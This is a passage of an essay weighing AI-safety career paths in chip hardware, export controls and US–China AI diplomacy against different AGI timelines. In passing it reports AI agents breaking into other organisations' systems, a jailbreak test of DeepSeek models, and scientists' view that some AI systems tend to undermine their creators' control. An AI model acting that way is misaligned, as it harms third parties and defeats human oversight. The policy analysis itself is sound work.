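80,000 Hours says that learning security takes much longer than learning enough about AI, but doesn't estimate how many years a beginner would need. It suggests that newcomers quickly become expert in one narrow subject, such as a particular method for verifying hardware, or join a technical fellowship. If training takes three years, which is only a guess, someone who begins in 2027 will be ready in 2030. That would be too late for Lifland's median date, but they could still help complete and run the first SL5 data centres.

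The graduate choosing between a policy job and China training has no security background, so retraining in security would give her little influence in 2028. She could contribute sooner in policy, by helping to turn security advice into rules. But 80,000 Hours says that the people shaping AI governance often lack deep security expertise, and she would too. She would need to work with experienced engineers, who are already scarce.

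## Hardware expertise, chip controls and export restrictions

Someone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it, and training a rival model takes many more. Governments can count, inspect and restrict chips in ways that don't work for software, which gives people who understand AI hardware some influence over who can build advanced AI and how soon.

### Why chips are easier to control than software

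Few firms design AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips supply over 60% of the world's AI compute, with Google's and Amazon's supplying much of the rest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* tracks only these three, AMD and China's Huawei, because the five account for the large majority of the total. Manufacturing is even more concentrated. Factories in Taiwan make most of the best chips, and they depend on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make.

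Chips are also physical goods, and many cross borders. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

A developer needs so many chips that they are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the chips in the database at its launch would have drawn over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A rule that bound those five companies would reach most of the world's AI chips, although they rent many of them to others.

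### What hardware experts add to policy

Rules on chips are easy to get wrong. In October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but the rule applied only to chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia then sold China the H800, a version of the restricted H100 with slower data exchange. Epoch AI's sales table lists the two chips as equal in operations per second, and Nvidia sold about 116,000 H800s in 2023. Commerce tightened the rule in October 2023. An engineer who knew how easily Nvidia could change one specification might have closed this loophole a year earlier.

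The next chip for China, the H20, had only about 15% of the H100's processing power, but it had fast memory, which matters a lot for running a finished model. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while operations per second had grown only 2.6-fold. Its measure of capacity also counts memory and the links between chips. A limit based on operations alone will be an increasingly poor measure of what a chip can do.

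Hardware experts can also check claims about how much compute someone has or has used. The number of operations in a training run is roughly

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × seconds

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, for example, uses satellite images, a model of the cooling equipment and Huawei's disclosures to estimate that the company's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, holds the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. If each performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, a run of 10²⁶ operations, fewer than xAI used for Grok-3, would take about 36 days. An inspector could therefore reject a claim that the site is too small for such a run, but would need other evidence to tell whether Huawei had done one.

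The third contribution is to build hardware-enabled mechanisms. These could verify a chip's location, keep a tamper-proof count of its operations, prevent it from joining a cluster above a certain size, or disable it unless a regulator renews its licence. The chip's owner may want to defeat the mechanism, and can open the chip in a laboratory. Makers of today's commercial chips generally don't try to defend against physical attacks, so many of these ideas need new designs.

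### From research to most of the world's chips

One of Campos's readers argued that compute governance would take too long to help if advanced AI arrives early, because new chips need several years to make up most of the world's supply. The table checks this argument for a feature that requires new chips. The January 2027 start date and the first three durations are assumptions.

| Step | Time needed | Finished in the fast case | Finished in the slow case |
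|---|---|---|---|
| Research and a working prototype | 1–2 years | January 2028 | January 2029 |
| Design of a chip that includes it | 2–3 years | January 2030 | January 2032 |
| Manufacture and first deliveries | 6–12 months | July 2030 | January 2033 |
| Spread to 84% of the world's compute | 2 years | July 2032 | January 2035 |

The table leaves out the legal mandate because lawmakers can work on it while engineers design the chip. In practice, designers may not add an expensive feature until they know that every competitor must add it too. If they waited two years for a law before starting the design, the fast case would be delayed by up to a year and the slow case might not be delayed at all, depending on how long the research took. A feature that misses the design deadline for one chip generation may also have to wait about two years for the next. H100s first went on sale in the third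 quarter of 2022 and the next generation, Blackwell, in the fourth quarter of 2024. Rubin began shipping in 2026.

The last row comes from a simple calculation. Suppose the world's stock of compute grows by a factor of g a year and nobody retires any chips. The stock k years ago was then smaller by a factor of gᵏ, so

share of compute in chips more than k years old = g⁻ᵏ

Epoch AI estimates that the compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. If additions keep growing at a steady rate, the whole stock eventually grows at that rate too, so 2.5 is a reasonable value for g. It may be slightly low for the recent past, because Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the stock tripled in 2025. In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected slower growth of 2.25-fold a year.

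| Yearly growth of the stock | Share older than 1 year | Older than 2 years | Older than 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 11% | 4% |
| 2.5 | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| 2.25 | 44% | 20% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 44% | 30% |

When the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, half of it is less than about nine months old. The reader's claim is therefore too pessimistic at present growth rates, and spreading the feature takes only about two of the five and a half to eight years in the first table. The claim would be much closer to the truth if growth fell to 1.5-fold a year, for example because data centres couldn't get enough electricity.

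How quickly and how widely the feature spreads also depends on which chips have it. If only Nvidia adopted it and kept 60% of sales, the feature would take about two years to reach half the world's compute and could never reach more than 60%.

New generations of Nvidia's AI chips have overtaken older ones quickly. In Epoch's table, H100s and H800s took about a year from their first sales to match the total compute of the older A100s and A800s sold since the start of 2022. By the end of 2023, the newer chips made up about three-quarters of the combined compute. The table leaves out A100s sold before 2022, and 2023 was an exceptional year. But a similar shift happened in 2025, when Blackwell chips largely displaced the H100 and its successor, the H200, in Nvidia's sales.

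Old chips can remain dangerous even as their share of the world's compute falls. Going by Epoch's estimates, the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If every chip sold after that had a new safety feature, the older chips would provide only 16% of the world's compute by the end of 2027, but that would still be about 33 times as much as xAI had at the end of 2025. A rule meant to constrain whoever trains the largest models could still work, but one meant to stop anyone from training a model like today's best could not, because the older chips would be enough to train one.

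In spring, Greenblatt forecast an even chance that AI research would be fully automated by March 2031, only months after the first new chips would ship in the fast case. Work on new chips is therefore of little use to anyone who expects AGI before 2030, but if the Forecasting Research Institute's dates are right, the chips would be ready long before AGI.

### Measures that need no new chips

The quickest option, which Campos suggested, is to require companies to report large training runs. Developers already know how many chips they used and for how long, so they could report these figures as soon as the rule took effect. To catch dishonest companies, a regulator needs independent evidence, such as electricity use, chip purchases or records from the cloud company that rented out the chips.

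Software can also check a chip's location. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, since the message travels there and back. A reply that fast to a server in Kuala Lumpur would show that a chip exported to Malaysia wasn't in China. A smuggler can only delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away than it is.

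The method relies on the key staying inside the chip and the chip being online. If a chip stops replying, the exporter learns that something is wrong but not where the chip went. The check also doesn't reveal who is using the chip, and Chinese companies can generally rent compute outside China under current American rules, subject to some restrictions on customers and uses.

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would require location verification for exported AI chips. It was introduced in the House in May 2025, and the Foreign Affairs Committee passed it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Days earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July,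 *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article posted by Senator Banks's office, reported that the Senate's annual defence bill would include the act and two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, though it was uncertain whether the defence bill would pass.

The bill's deadlines show how much sooner controls could start if they used existing hardware. Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to put the location requirement in place, according to Legis1. Stronger protections would follow in phases, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the Senate version, *Chip Security Act*. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner notes that companies could meet the first requirement with physical inspections or software. If Congress passed such a law in January 2027, location checks could start that July, three years before the first chips in the fast case above.

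The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location checks would allow more exports with less smuggling. Without them, it says, Commerce has to choose between restricting sales so broadly that customers turn to Chinese chips and approving more sales that smugglers can divert. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* opposes the checks, warning that they could give attackers a new way into the systems that the chips power. That risk depends heavily on the design, because a signed reply to a timed message gives an attacker much less to exploit than a remote switch that can turn the chip off. Hardware specialists can help legislators write a bill that permits the signed reply without requiring the switch.

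### How much compute smugglers have moved

The case for location checks depends partly on how many chips reach China illegally. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate was about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

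Nobody counts smuggled chips directly, so Epoch combined two estimates. The first started from indictments and press reports of chips leaving legal supply chains, which added up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch discounted this total for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators find about a quarter of the trade. The second multiplied the number of black-market vendors in China by the volume each was likely to sell. The first estimate came to about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second to about 700,000. They aren't fully independent, since some sources describe both how chips left and who bought them, but they make it unlikely that the trade is trivial.

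Trade statistics add some support. China recorded $3.8 billion in server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion in exports to China, according to Epoch AI.

China had bought legally or made about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by then. On these figures, even perfect enforcement against smuggling would have cut its compute by about a third on the median estimate, or by between a fifth and somewhat over half across the interval. That would have been a substantial loss for a country already far behind, but location checks wouldn't have recovered the chips already in China.

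Prosecutors and informants can also help enforce chip controls quickly. In May 2026, the Senate unanimously passed a bill to reward whistleblowers who report chip smuggling (NTD, *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling*, 2026). Detection works partly because smugglers who are caught once often leave records of earlier shipments. An analyst who can match serial numbers, trade data and power use would be useful to investigators almost immediately.

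### Changes in US licensing and Chinese chip output

American policy has changed direction several times since 2022, and China has sometimes refused chips that Washington was willing to sell.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | US restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China |
| October 2023 | US tightens the rules |
| April 2025 | US requires a licence for the H20 |
| July 2025 | US lifts the H20 restriction, and China then restricts H20 imports |
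| December 2025 | US announces that it will approve sales of the H200 |
| January 2026 | China reportedly lets three large technology companies buy H200s |

An H200 does nearly seven times as many operations a second as an H20, so the December decision was a large concession. Chris McGuire opposed it in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, arguing that Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should remain. Supporters of selling argue that Chinese buyers will otherwise buy from Huawei, which can use the money to improve. The Institute for Progress (IFP) answers that Huawei already has more demand than it can meet, because controls on chipmaking equipment limit its production. IFP also expects China to create demand for domestic chips whatever the US does, and China's restrictions on the H20 support that view.

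Diplomacy also contributed to the changes. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, China had cut off supplies of rare-earth minerals and magnets to the US, and Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the US had to resume Nvidia sales to restart those shipments. A control that looks effective on technical grounds may not last if the other country can retaliate.

Huawei is still far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's best chip has roughly half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits next to the processor. Without foreign HBM, Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028, and Epoch expects its chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

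People who doubt the controls can point to how well Chinese developers have adapted. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes popular models that already run on Chinese chips and some developers who are beginning to train on those chips. It also links scarce compute to the efficient open models that have since spread abroad. But SemiAnalysis reports that DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, delayed a model by trying to train on Huawei chips. Poor software is part of the problem. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that, for at least the next few years, Chinese developers will prefer Western chips when they can get them.

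The evidence to 2026 favours the view that controls have limited China's compute. It is a much weaker guide to the 2030s, because a chip industry takes many years to build and China would still be behind today on either reading.

### Why export controls may help early and harm later

Ord argued that controls may have backfired by 2035, because they give China a reason to build its own chip industry and it will have had 13 years since 2022 to do so. He added that the White House had considered this while drafting the controls but was focused on shorter timelines. If he is right, the controls help keep the US ahead if AI arrives early but undermine that goal if it arrives late.

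The chip-stock formula strengthens the argument. If the US refuses to sell China a chip in 2027 and AI arrives in 2028, that chip would have been a useful part of China's supply. By 2035, if compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, all the chips that existed in 2027 would provide less than 0.1% of the world's compute, and even at 1.5-fold growth they would provide only 4%. So by then, almost all the remaining effect of the refusal would come through its influence on China's own industry.

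How soon the sign changes depends on how strong that influence is. Suppose, for illustration, that controls cut China's compute in 2027 to 40% of what it would otherwise be, but make its supply grow faster in every later year than it would have without them.

| Extra growth a year because of the controls | Year in which China has as much compute as without controls |
|---|---|
| 5% | Late 2045 |
| 10% | 2036 |
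| 20% | 2032 |

After that year, controls leave China with more compute than free trade would have. Nobody has measured how much the controls add to the growth of Chinese chip production. The effect would be small if China was determined to make its own chips anyway, as IFP thinks, and larger if Chinese companies would otherwise have been content to buy from Nvidia.

Ord's argument applies less clearly to controls on chipmaking equipment. Those controls also give China a reason to develop substitutes, but they deny it the machines it needs in the meantime. Refusing to sell a machine affects the chips it would have made over many years, so equipment controls matter more if AI arrives in the 2030s, while controls on finished chips matter most if it arrives in the next few years. The main risk to equipment controls is that China learns to make its own advanced lithography machines. A commenter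 on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* expected China to be well behind in 2027 but gave it a "very serious chance" of overtaking the US in compute after 2030, because by then it might be making these machines while American data centres run short of power.

A later date also leaves more time for a war over Taiwan, and Ord thought such a war could deprive the West of its biggest source of chips. China would suffer too. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the US.

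An official who wants to keep options open could license chip sales year by year and keep the equipment controls in place, since she can reverse a licensing decision in weeks but can't take back a machine once it's sold. All these controls matter less to someone who thinks Chinese leadership in AI would be no worse than American leadership.

### Which hardware jobs suit which dates

Training times vary more in hardware than in the other fields, except China-related work. The table gives rough estimates, assuming people apply for jobs in early 2027 and begin any degree that autumn.

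| Role | Preparation | When useful work could start |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced chip engineer advising a government | A job search or a policy fellowship | 2027 or 2028 |
| Firmware or security engineer building location checks | Little beyond existing skills | 2027 |
| Analyst who estimates compute or traces smuggling | About a year of learning on the job | 2028 |
| New chip designer | Master's degree and about three years in industry | 2032 |
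| Head of a government hardware research programme | Doctorate and about five years in industry | 2036 to 2038 |

The first three roles suit someone who expects AI to arrive early. Engineers can help Commerce set thresholds for the next licence, design software checks for chips already on sale, or estimate what a foreign data centre can do. The last two roles suit someone who expects AI in the late 2030s or beyond. A designer who starts work in 2032 might see her first safety feature on sale around 2035, and it would take another year or two to spread.

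The last row follows the plan in *What does it mean to become an expert in AI Hardware?*, which a graduate student in quantum computing hardware wrote in early 2021. He considered spending about five years in industry after his doctorate, then applying to manage a programme at one of the US government's research agencies. His post also describes shorter routes, including a master's in public policy. Danny Hernandez, who forecast hardware trends at OpenAI, thought that adding this degree to a hardware background could quickly make someone one of the most credentialed people in the field. On the dates used here, an engineer who took that route would finish in 2029, so a fellowship is the better choice for someone who expects AI in 2028.

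A forecaster who replied to the student had struggled to get time with hardware experts, most of whom knew only one narrow, near-term subject. The shortage of experts may have eased, since more people have entered compute governance since 2021. But the reply suggests that a mid-career engineer who can explain several parts of the supply chain is more useful than another newcomer who has read about all of them.

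The graduate choosing between a policy job and China training has no engineering background, so she is unlikely to design a chip before the late 2030s, but she could learn export licensing in a policy job within about a year. With the China training, she could study Chinese chipmakers from their own documents, which would help answer the question that most affects the long-term value of export controls.

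The student also noted a drawback of training inside the chip industry. An engineer who spends years making AI chips faster may make advanced AI arrive sooner without making it safer. One engineer has a tiny effect on when it arrives, but her chance of getting a safety feature into a chip is also tiny. She can reduce this problem by working on security or verification from the start.

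## China-related work and agreement between the great powers

Export controls can slow Chinese AI developers, but they don't make those developers more careful or help either government respond when an AI agent breaks into computers in the other country. Working on both problems requires people who understand China and whom Chinese scientists and officials trust.

### Three activities with different lead times

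Some of these people build AI safety expertise inside China by doing safety research at universities or at companies such as DeepSeek. Senior researchers may also train students and advise officials, but reaching a senior post takes many years. According to 80,000 Hours, most Chinese think tanks and university departments have ties to the government, which gives their researchers a more direct route to policy than researchers at many American or British think tanks have.

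Others advise Western governments on China. An analyst in Washington might read a new Chinese regulation and explain it to an official the next day. Jeff Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter ChinAI, has observed that Western coverage of AI quickly appears in Chinese but the reverse isn't true. Someone who already reads Chinese well can therefore help almost immediately.

Negotiators try to get the two governments to agree. They include diplomats, the technical experts who draft the details, and the academics who take part in unofficial "track-two" talks. When this work succeeds depends on political openings, which nobody can schedule.

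80,000 Hours recommends China-related work to people who are an especially good fit, though it describes its own investigation as shallow. It reasons that safety is a global public good, so a country that slows down to test its models bears the whole burden but gets only part of the benefit. Suppose that caution sets a country back by 3 units and benefits each of the two powers by 2. Neither will act alone, because it would lose 1 unit overall, but if both act, each gains 1. 80,000 Hours also thinks growing Chinese interest in safety makes the problem somewhat tractable.

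Campos, Delaney, and Taylor and MacAskill all consider work inside China more valuable if advanced AI arrives later. They argue that the work is slow and that China is more likely to lead in AI by then. The work is clearly slow for a newcomer, but a Chinese developer could matter a great deal without leading.

### How far Chinese models trail American ones

At the start of 2026, Epoch AI compared American and Chinese models on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Every model that had led the index since 2023 was American. Chinese developers had taken between four and fourteen months to match an American score, with an average of seven.

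AISI, the British institute, reported in December 2025 that the best open models were roughly four to eight months behind the best closed ones. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so this gives a rough second estimate of the gap between Chinese and American models, though it does not compare the countries directly. Epoch AI's October 2026 figure for cyber capabilities is similar, at six or seven months. All the estimates may understate how far behind Chinese developers are, because developers can tune models to do well on familiar benchmarks and American companies sometimes hold back their best models, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

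The same delay also leaves a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking task models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model seven months behind the leader could complete tasks only about a third as long as the leader can (2^(7/4.7) ≈ 2.8). At the earlier rate of eight months per doubling, it could complete tasks more than half as long.

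The delay might grow if AI speeds up research at American companies first. If an American leader kept up the 1.9-fold pace that METR estimated for Anthropic while Chinese developers continued at the old one, the delay after t months would be

delay = 7 + 0.9t

or about 18 months after a year. The true figure would probably be lower, because Chinese developers also use AI in their research and can copy American ideas. On the other hand, they have much less compute.

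If the first company to automate AI research gains control of events within months, a Chinese company a year behind may have little effect on the outcome. But if the danger comes from any model that can do enough damage, that company matters more, because it will soon have such a model and may publish the weights. If open models stay six or seven months behind, one could match GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability by about April 2027.

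Chinese models may also have weaker safeguards. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several DeepSeek models with a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training). The most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models in the test. The centre is part of the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI, and the models are now old. But if even part of the difference remains, a safety engineer at a leading Chinese company could do a lot of good before 2028.

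Short AI timelines make starting to learn Mandarin less valuable, but they may make work by people already in a Chinese laboratory more valuable.

### Chinese officials and researchers on AI risk

China's AI governance framework 2.0, published in 2025, acknowledges that people could lose control of AI and that AI could help someone misuse chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Leading Chinese scientists went further at an international dialogue in Shanghai that year, agreeing with foreign colleagues that some AI systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them.

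Xi Jinping told Trump in November 2026 that China and the United States should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to the state news agency Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

Chinese officials usually discuss AI safety together with access to AI. At a conference in Shanghai in July, Xi called for international cooperation and warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). In November, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called AI a common asset of humanity and urged countries not to form exclusive groups to govern it, according to UA.News' *China urges against blocs in AI development*. An American negotiator who proposes limits on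 AI should therefore expect questions about chips. An agreement to keep dangerous model weights secret would be especially awkward for China, because Xi also promotes open-source AI.

China's binding rules are better evidence of what its officials will enforce than their speeches, which commit them to little. Since 2023, companies that offer generative AI have had to go through security assessments and register their algorithms with the government. This shows that China can impose rules on its AI companies, but much of the regulation concerns political content, so it is weak evidence that officials worry about losing control of AI.

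### The US–China dialogue of 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, six months after Presidents Xi and Biden agreed to hold such talks. In November 2024, the two presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration resumed discussing AI with China through trade talks. China's commerce ministry said in September 2026 that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under that arrangement, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue.

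When Xi visited Washington later that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
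| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and wrote that Xi seemed to like the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. The difference in wording is harmless as long as both sides mean the same technology, but they will need more precise language to agree on which incidents to report.

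In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

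Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump told other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This agreement is broader than the 2024 one on nuclear weapons, but much vaguer. No written statement from the talks mentions it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that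 the governments still have to decide what counts as a major operation and how much human involvement is enough.

The United States and China set 27 November for the next round of their AI dialogue, and their teams discussed the agenda and participants several times beforehand, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. It is unclear whether the round took place. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again in Miami in December.

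### What an incident channel needs

The events of summer 2026 show why a channel between the American and Chinese governments could help. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might mistake the break-in for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said it was unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

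In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, said the US and Chinese governments each first need a way to make their own companies report serious incidents. They then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and probably need technical staff to run the channel. Triolo thought an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in the other country would be likely to trigger a report. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

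OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would have met Triolo's threshold if the company had been Chinese, but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold would catch accidents early but might reveal what a company's models can do, which its government may want to keep secret. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well both sides protected such information.

In the United States, only state laws require AI companies to report serious incidents. A governance specialist who helps write a national requirement in 2027 would therefore also help the US–China channel, even if she doesn't speak Chinese.

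### How long international agreements have taken

Governments have agreed on communication much faster than on limits. The table measures time from a formal proposal or from the opening or announcement of talks.

| Agreement | Start | Signed | In use or in force | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington–Moscow hotline | December 1962 | June 1963 | August 1963 | 8 |
| New START, limits on long-range nuclear weapons | April 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | 22 |
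| Partial Test Ban Treaty, an end to nuclear tests above ground and under water | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 60 |
| INF Treaty, elimination of intermediate-range missiles | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 79 |

If the incident channel took as long to set up as the Washington–Moscow hotline did, it would open in May 2027. If negotiations on a binding limit on AI began in January 2027, the limit would come into force in November 2028 at the pace of New START, or in August 2033 at the pace of the INF Treaty. Under Greenblatt's spring forecast, fully automated AI research might arrive before even the faster treaty came into force, and would probably arrive before the slower one did.

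New START is also a generous comparison, because the United States and Russia had inspected each other's weapons for years under an earlier treaty and could reuse many of its methods. The United States and China have no such experience with AI. The table also leaves out talks that failed.

Negotiations can speed up when leaders want a result. The final talks on the Partial Test Ban Treaty took less than two weeks in July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis. But a crisis doesn't guarantee agreement. Chan thought an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most that US–China relations would allow.

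An American president can make some international agreements without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty requires. This saves time, but a later president can drop such an agreement more easily. That drawback matters a great deal to someone who expects transformative AI in 2040, because the agreement would have to survive at least three presidential elections, but it hardly matters to someone who expects transformative AI in 2028.

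### Why a limit needs inspections and a hotline doesn't

Negotiators finished the 1963 test ban quickly partly because they left out underground tests, which were the hardest to check. Seismologists at the time couldn't always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States and Britain wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union offered two or three. Countries could detect most tests in the air and under water from far away, so a ban on those didn't need inspectors. A treaty covering underground tests didn't open for signature until 1996, and it still isn't in force.

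A simple model shows why inspections matter so much for limits. Let b be a country's gain if both sides keep to the limit, ℓ its loss if it complies while the other side secretly cheats, and c the probability of that cheating. Joining is worthwhile if

(1 − c) × b > c × ℓ, which means c < b / (b + ℓ)

Suppose a limit on training advanced models has b = 1 and ℓ = 9, because a secret lead in AI could be very dangerous. The country should sign only if the chance of undetected cheating is below 10%. A false message through an incident channel does much less harm, since the recipient can compare it with other evidence. If b = 1 and ℓ = 0.2, the channel is worth having if the chance of being deceived is below 83%.

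A binding limit therefore has to wait until each side can detect cheating well enough, however keen the leaders are. For AI, inspectors could start by checking power use and chip purchases and visiting known data centres. If they need new chips that record their own use, the earlier estimates imply a wait until at least the early 2030s. Developing the checks early can shorten the wait. If the checks take three years to develop and the treaty takes two years to negotiate, doing one after the other takes five years, but a government that already has the checks when it starts negotiating needs only two. This makes verification a reasonable thing to work on even for an engineer who thinks that neither government wants a treaty today.

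A channel can start with far less trust, but people still have to use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had opened a direct telephone line 15 years earlier. An AI channel could fail in the same way if either government decides that silence is a useful protest. Regular contact between the two sides' technical staff might make that less likely, because they would have a reason to talk outside a crisis.

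### Limited influence and possible harm

People who doubt the value of China-related work can point out that two presidents and a few senior officials made the 2026 agreements, mostly around trade talks, with little sign that outside specialists influenced the timing. Foreigners face an even greater obstacle within China. 80,000 Hours says citizenship matters most in jobs close to the Chinese government, including many governance posts at universities and think tanks.

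The objection applies most to people who hope to bring about a treaty, and less to those who do the detailed work after a summit. Presidents can quickly agree to open a channel, but someone then has to define an incident and decide what a company must report. Stephen Wu, an investor who commented on the September agreement, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would qualify as an incident. A specialist who has worked out good answers in advance may have much more influence than her rank suggests. The objection also applies less to Chinese safety researchers, who aren't outsiders.

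Some China-related work could do harm. A researcher who joins a Chinese AI company may make its models safer, but she may also help it build them faster and worsen the race with American companies. 80,000 Hours thinks such a job is more promising if the company's leaders already care about the risks, since changing their minds from within is hard. It also warns against acting alone, because one person's mistake can damage relationships for everyone in the field. For example, an academic who leaked what a Chinese official said at a private meeting could end years of unofficial talks.

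### Legal and political risks to a career

Both governments restrict people with ties to the other side:

- The US restricts trade with several possible employers, including Huawei, SenseTime, Z.ai and the Beijing Academy of AI. Someone who works for one of them may struggle to get an American security clearance later.
- In 2021, China banned certain European academics and institutions, among them Europe's leading think tank on China, from travelling to the country or doing business there.
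- In 2023, China widened its counter-espionage law to cover more kinds of documents and data, which makes some ordinary research riskier.
- Chinese citizens who study abroad for more than six months may be barred from some public posts at home, while Britain vets Chinese students before they can take postgraduate courses in AI.

These risks especially reduce the value of long training, because a person can lose her access before she has used it. Suppose the graduate has a 5% chance each year, an invented figure, of permanently losing access to China for political reasons. Starting from 2027, she would have a 66% chance of still having access in 2035 and a 31% chance in 2050. The table applies these chances to the first example, in which the China training beat the policy job by 4.2 to 3.2.

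| Value of her training after she loses access | China training | Policy job |
|---|---|---|
| All of it remains | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Half of it remains | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| None of it remains | 1.9 | 3.2 |

Her choice therefore depends heavily on what she could still do from outside China. If she could advise a Western government using published Chinese documents, the two options would be almost equal. If her skills were useful only in Beijing, the policy job would be clearly better. This favours learning skills that are useful in both places, such as reading technical Chinese, over building a career on a few personal contacts. This reasoning applies less to a Chinese citizen who plans to stay in China.

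### Who can help now and who needs years

The US Foreign Service Institute, which trains American diplomats, allows English speakers 88 weeks of full-time study, or about 2,200 class hours, to reach a professional level in Mandarin. Someone who studied ten hours a week alongside a job would need more than four years. Regional knowledge usually takes another degree and time in the country. Tsinghua University's Schwarzman Scholars programme, one of the routes 80,000 Hours suggests, offers a one-year master's degree taught in English, so students can get to know Beijing before their Chinese is good.

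Trust depends on repeated meetings over several years, and a change of officials can undo much of it. There is no standard estimate of how long it takes to build, so the table gives rough estimates for people who start in January 2027.

| Person | Preparation | When useful work could start |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher already at a Chinese company or university | None | 2027 |
| Fluent Mandarin speaker who knows AI policy | A job search | 2027 |
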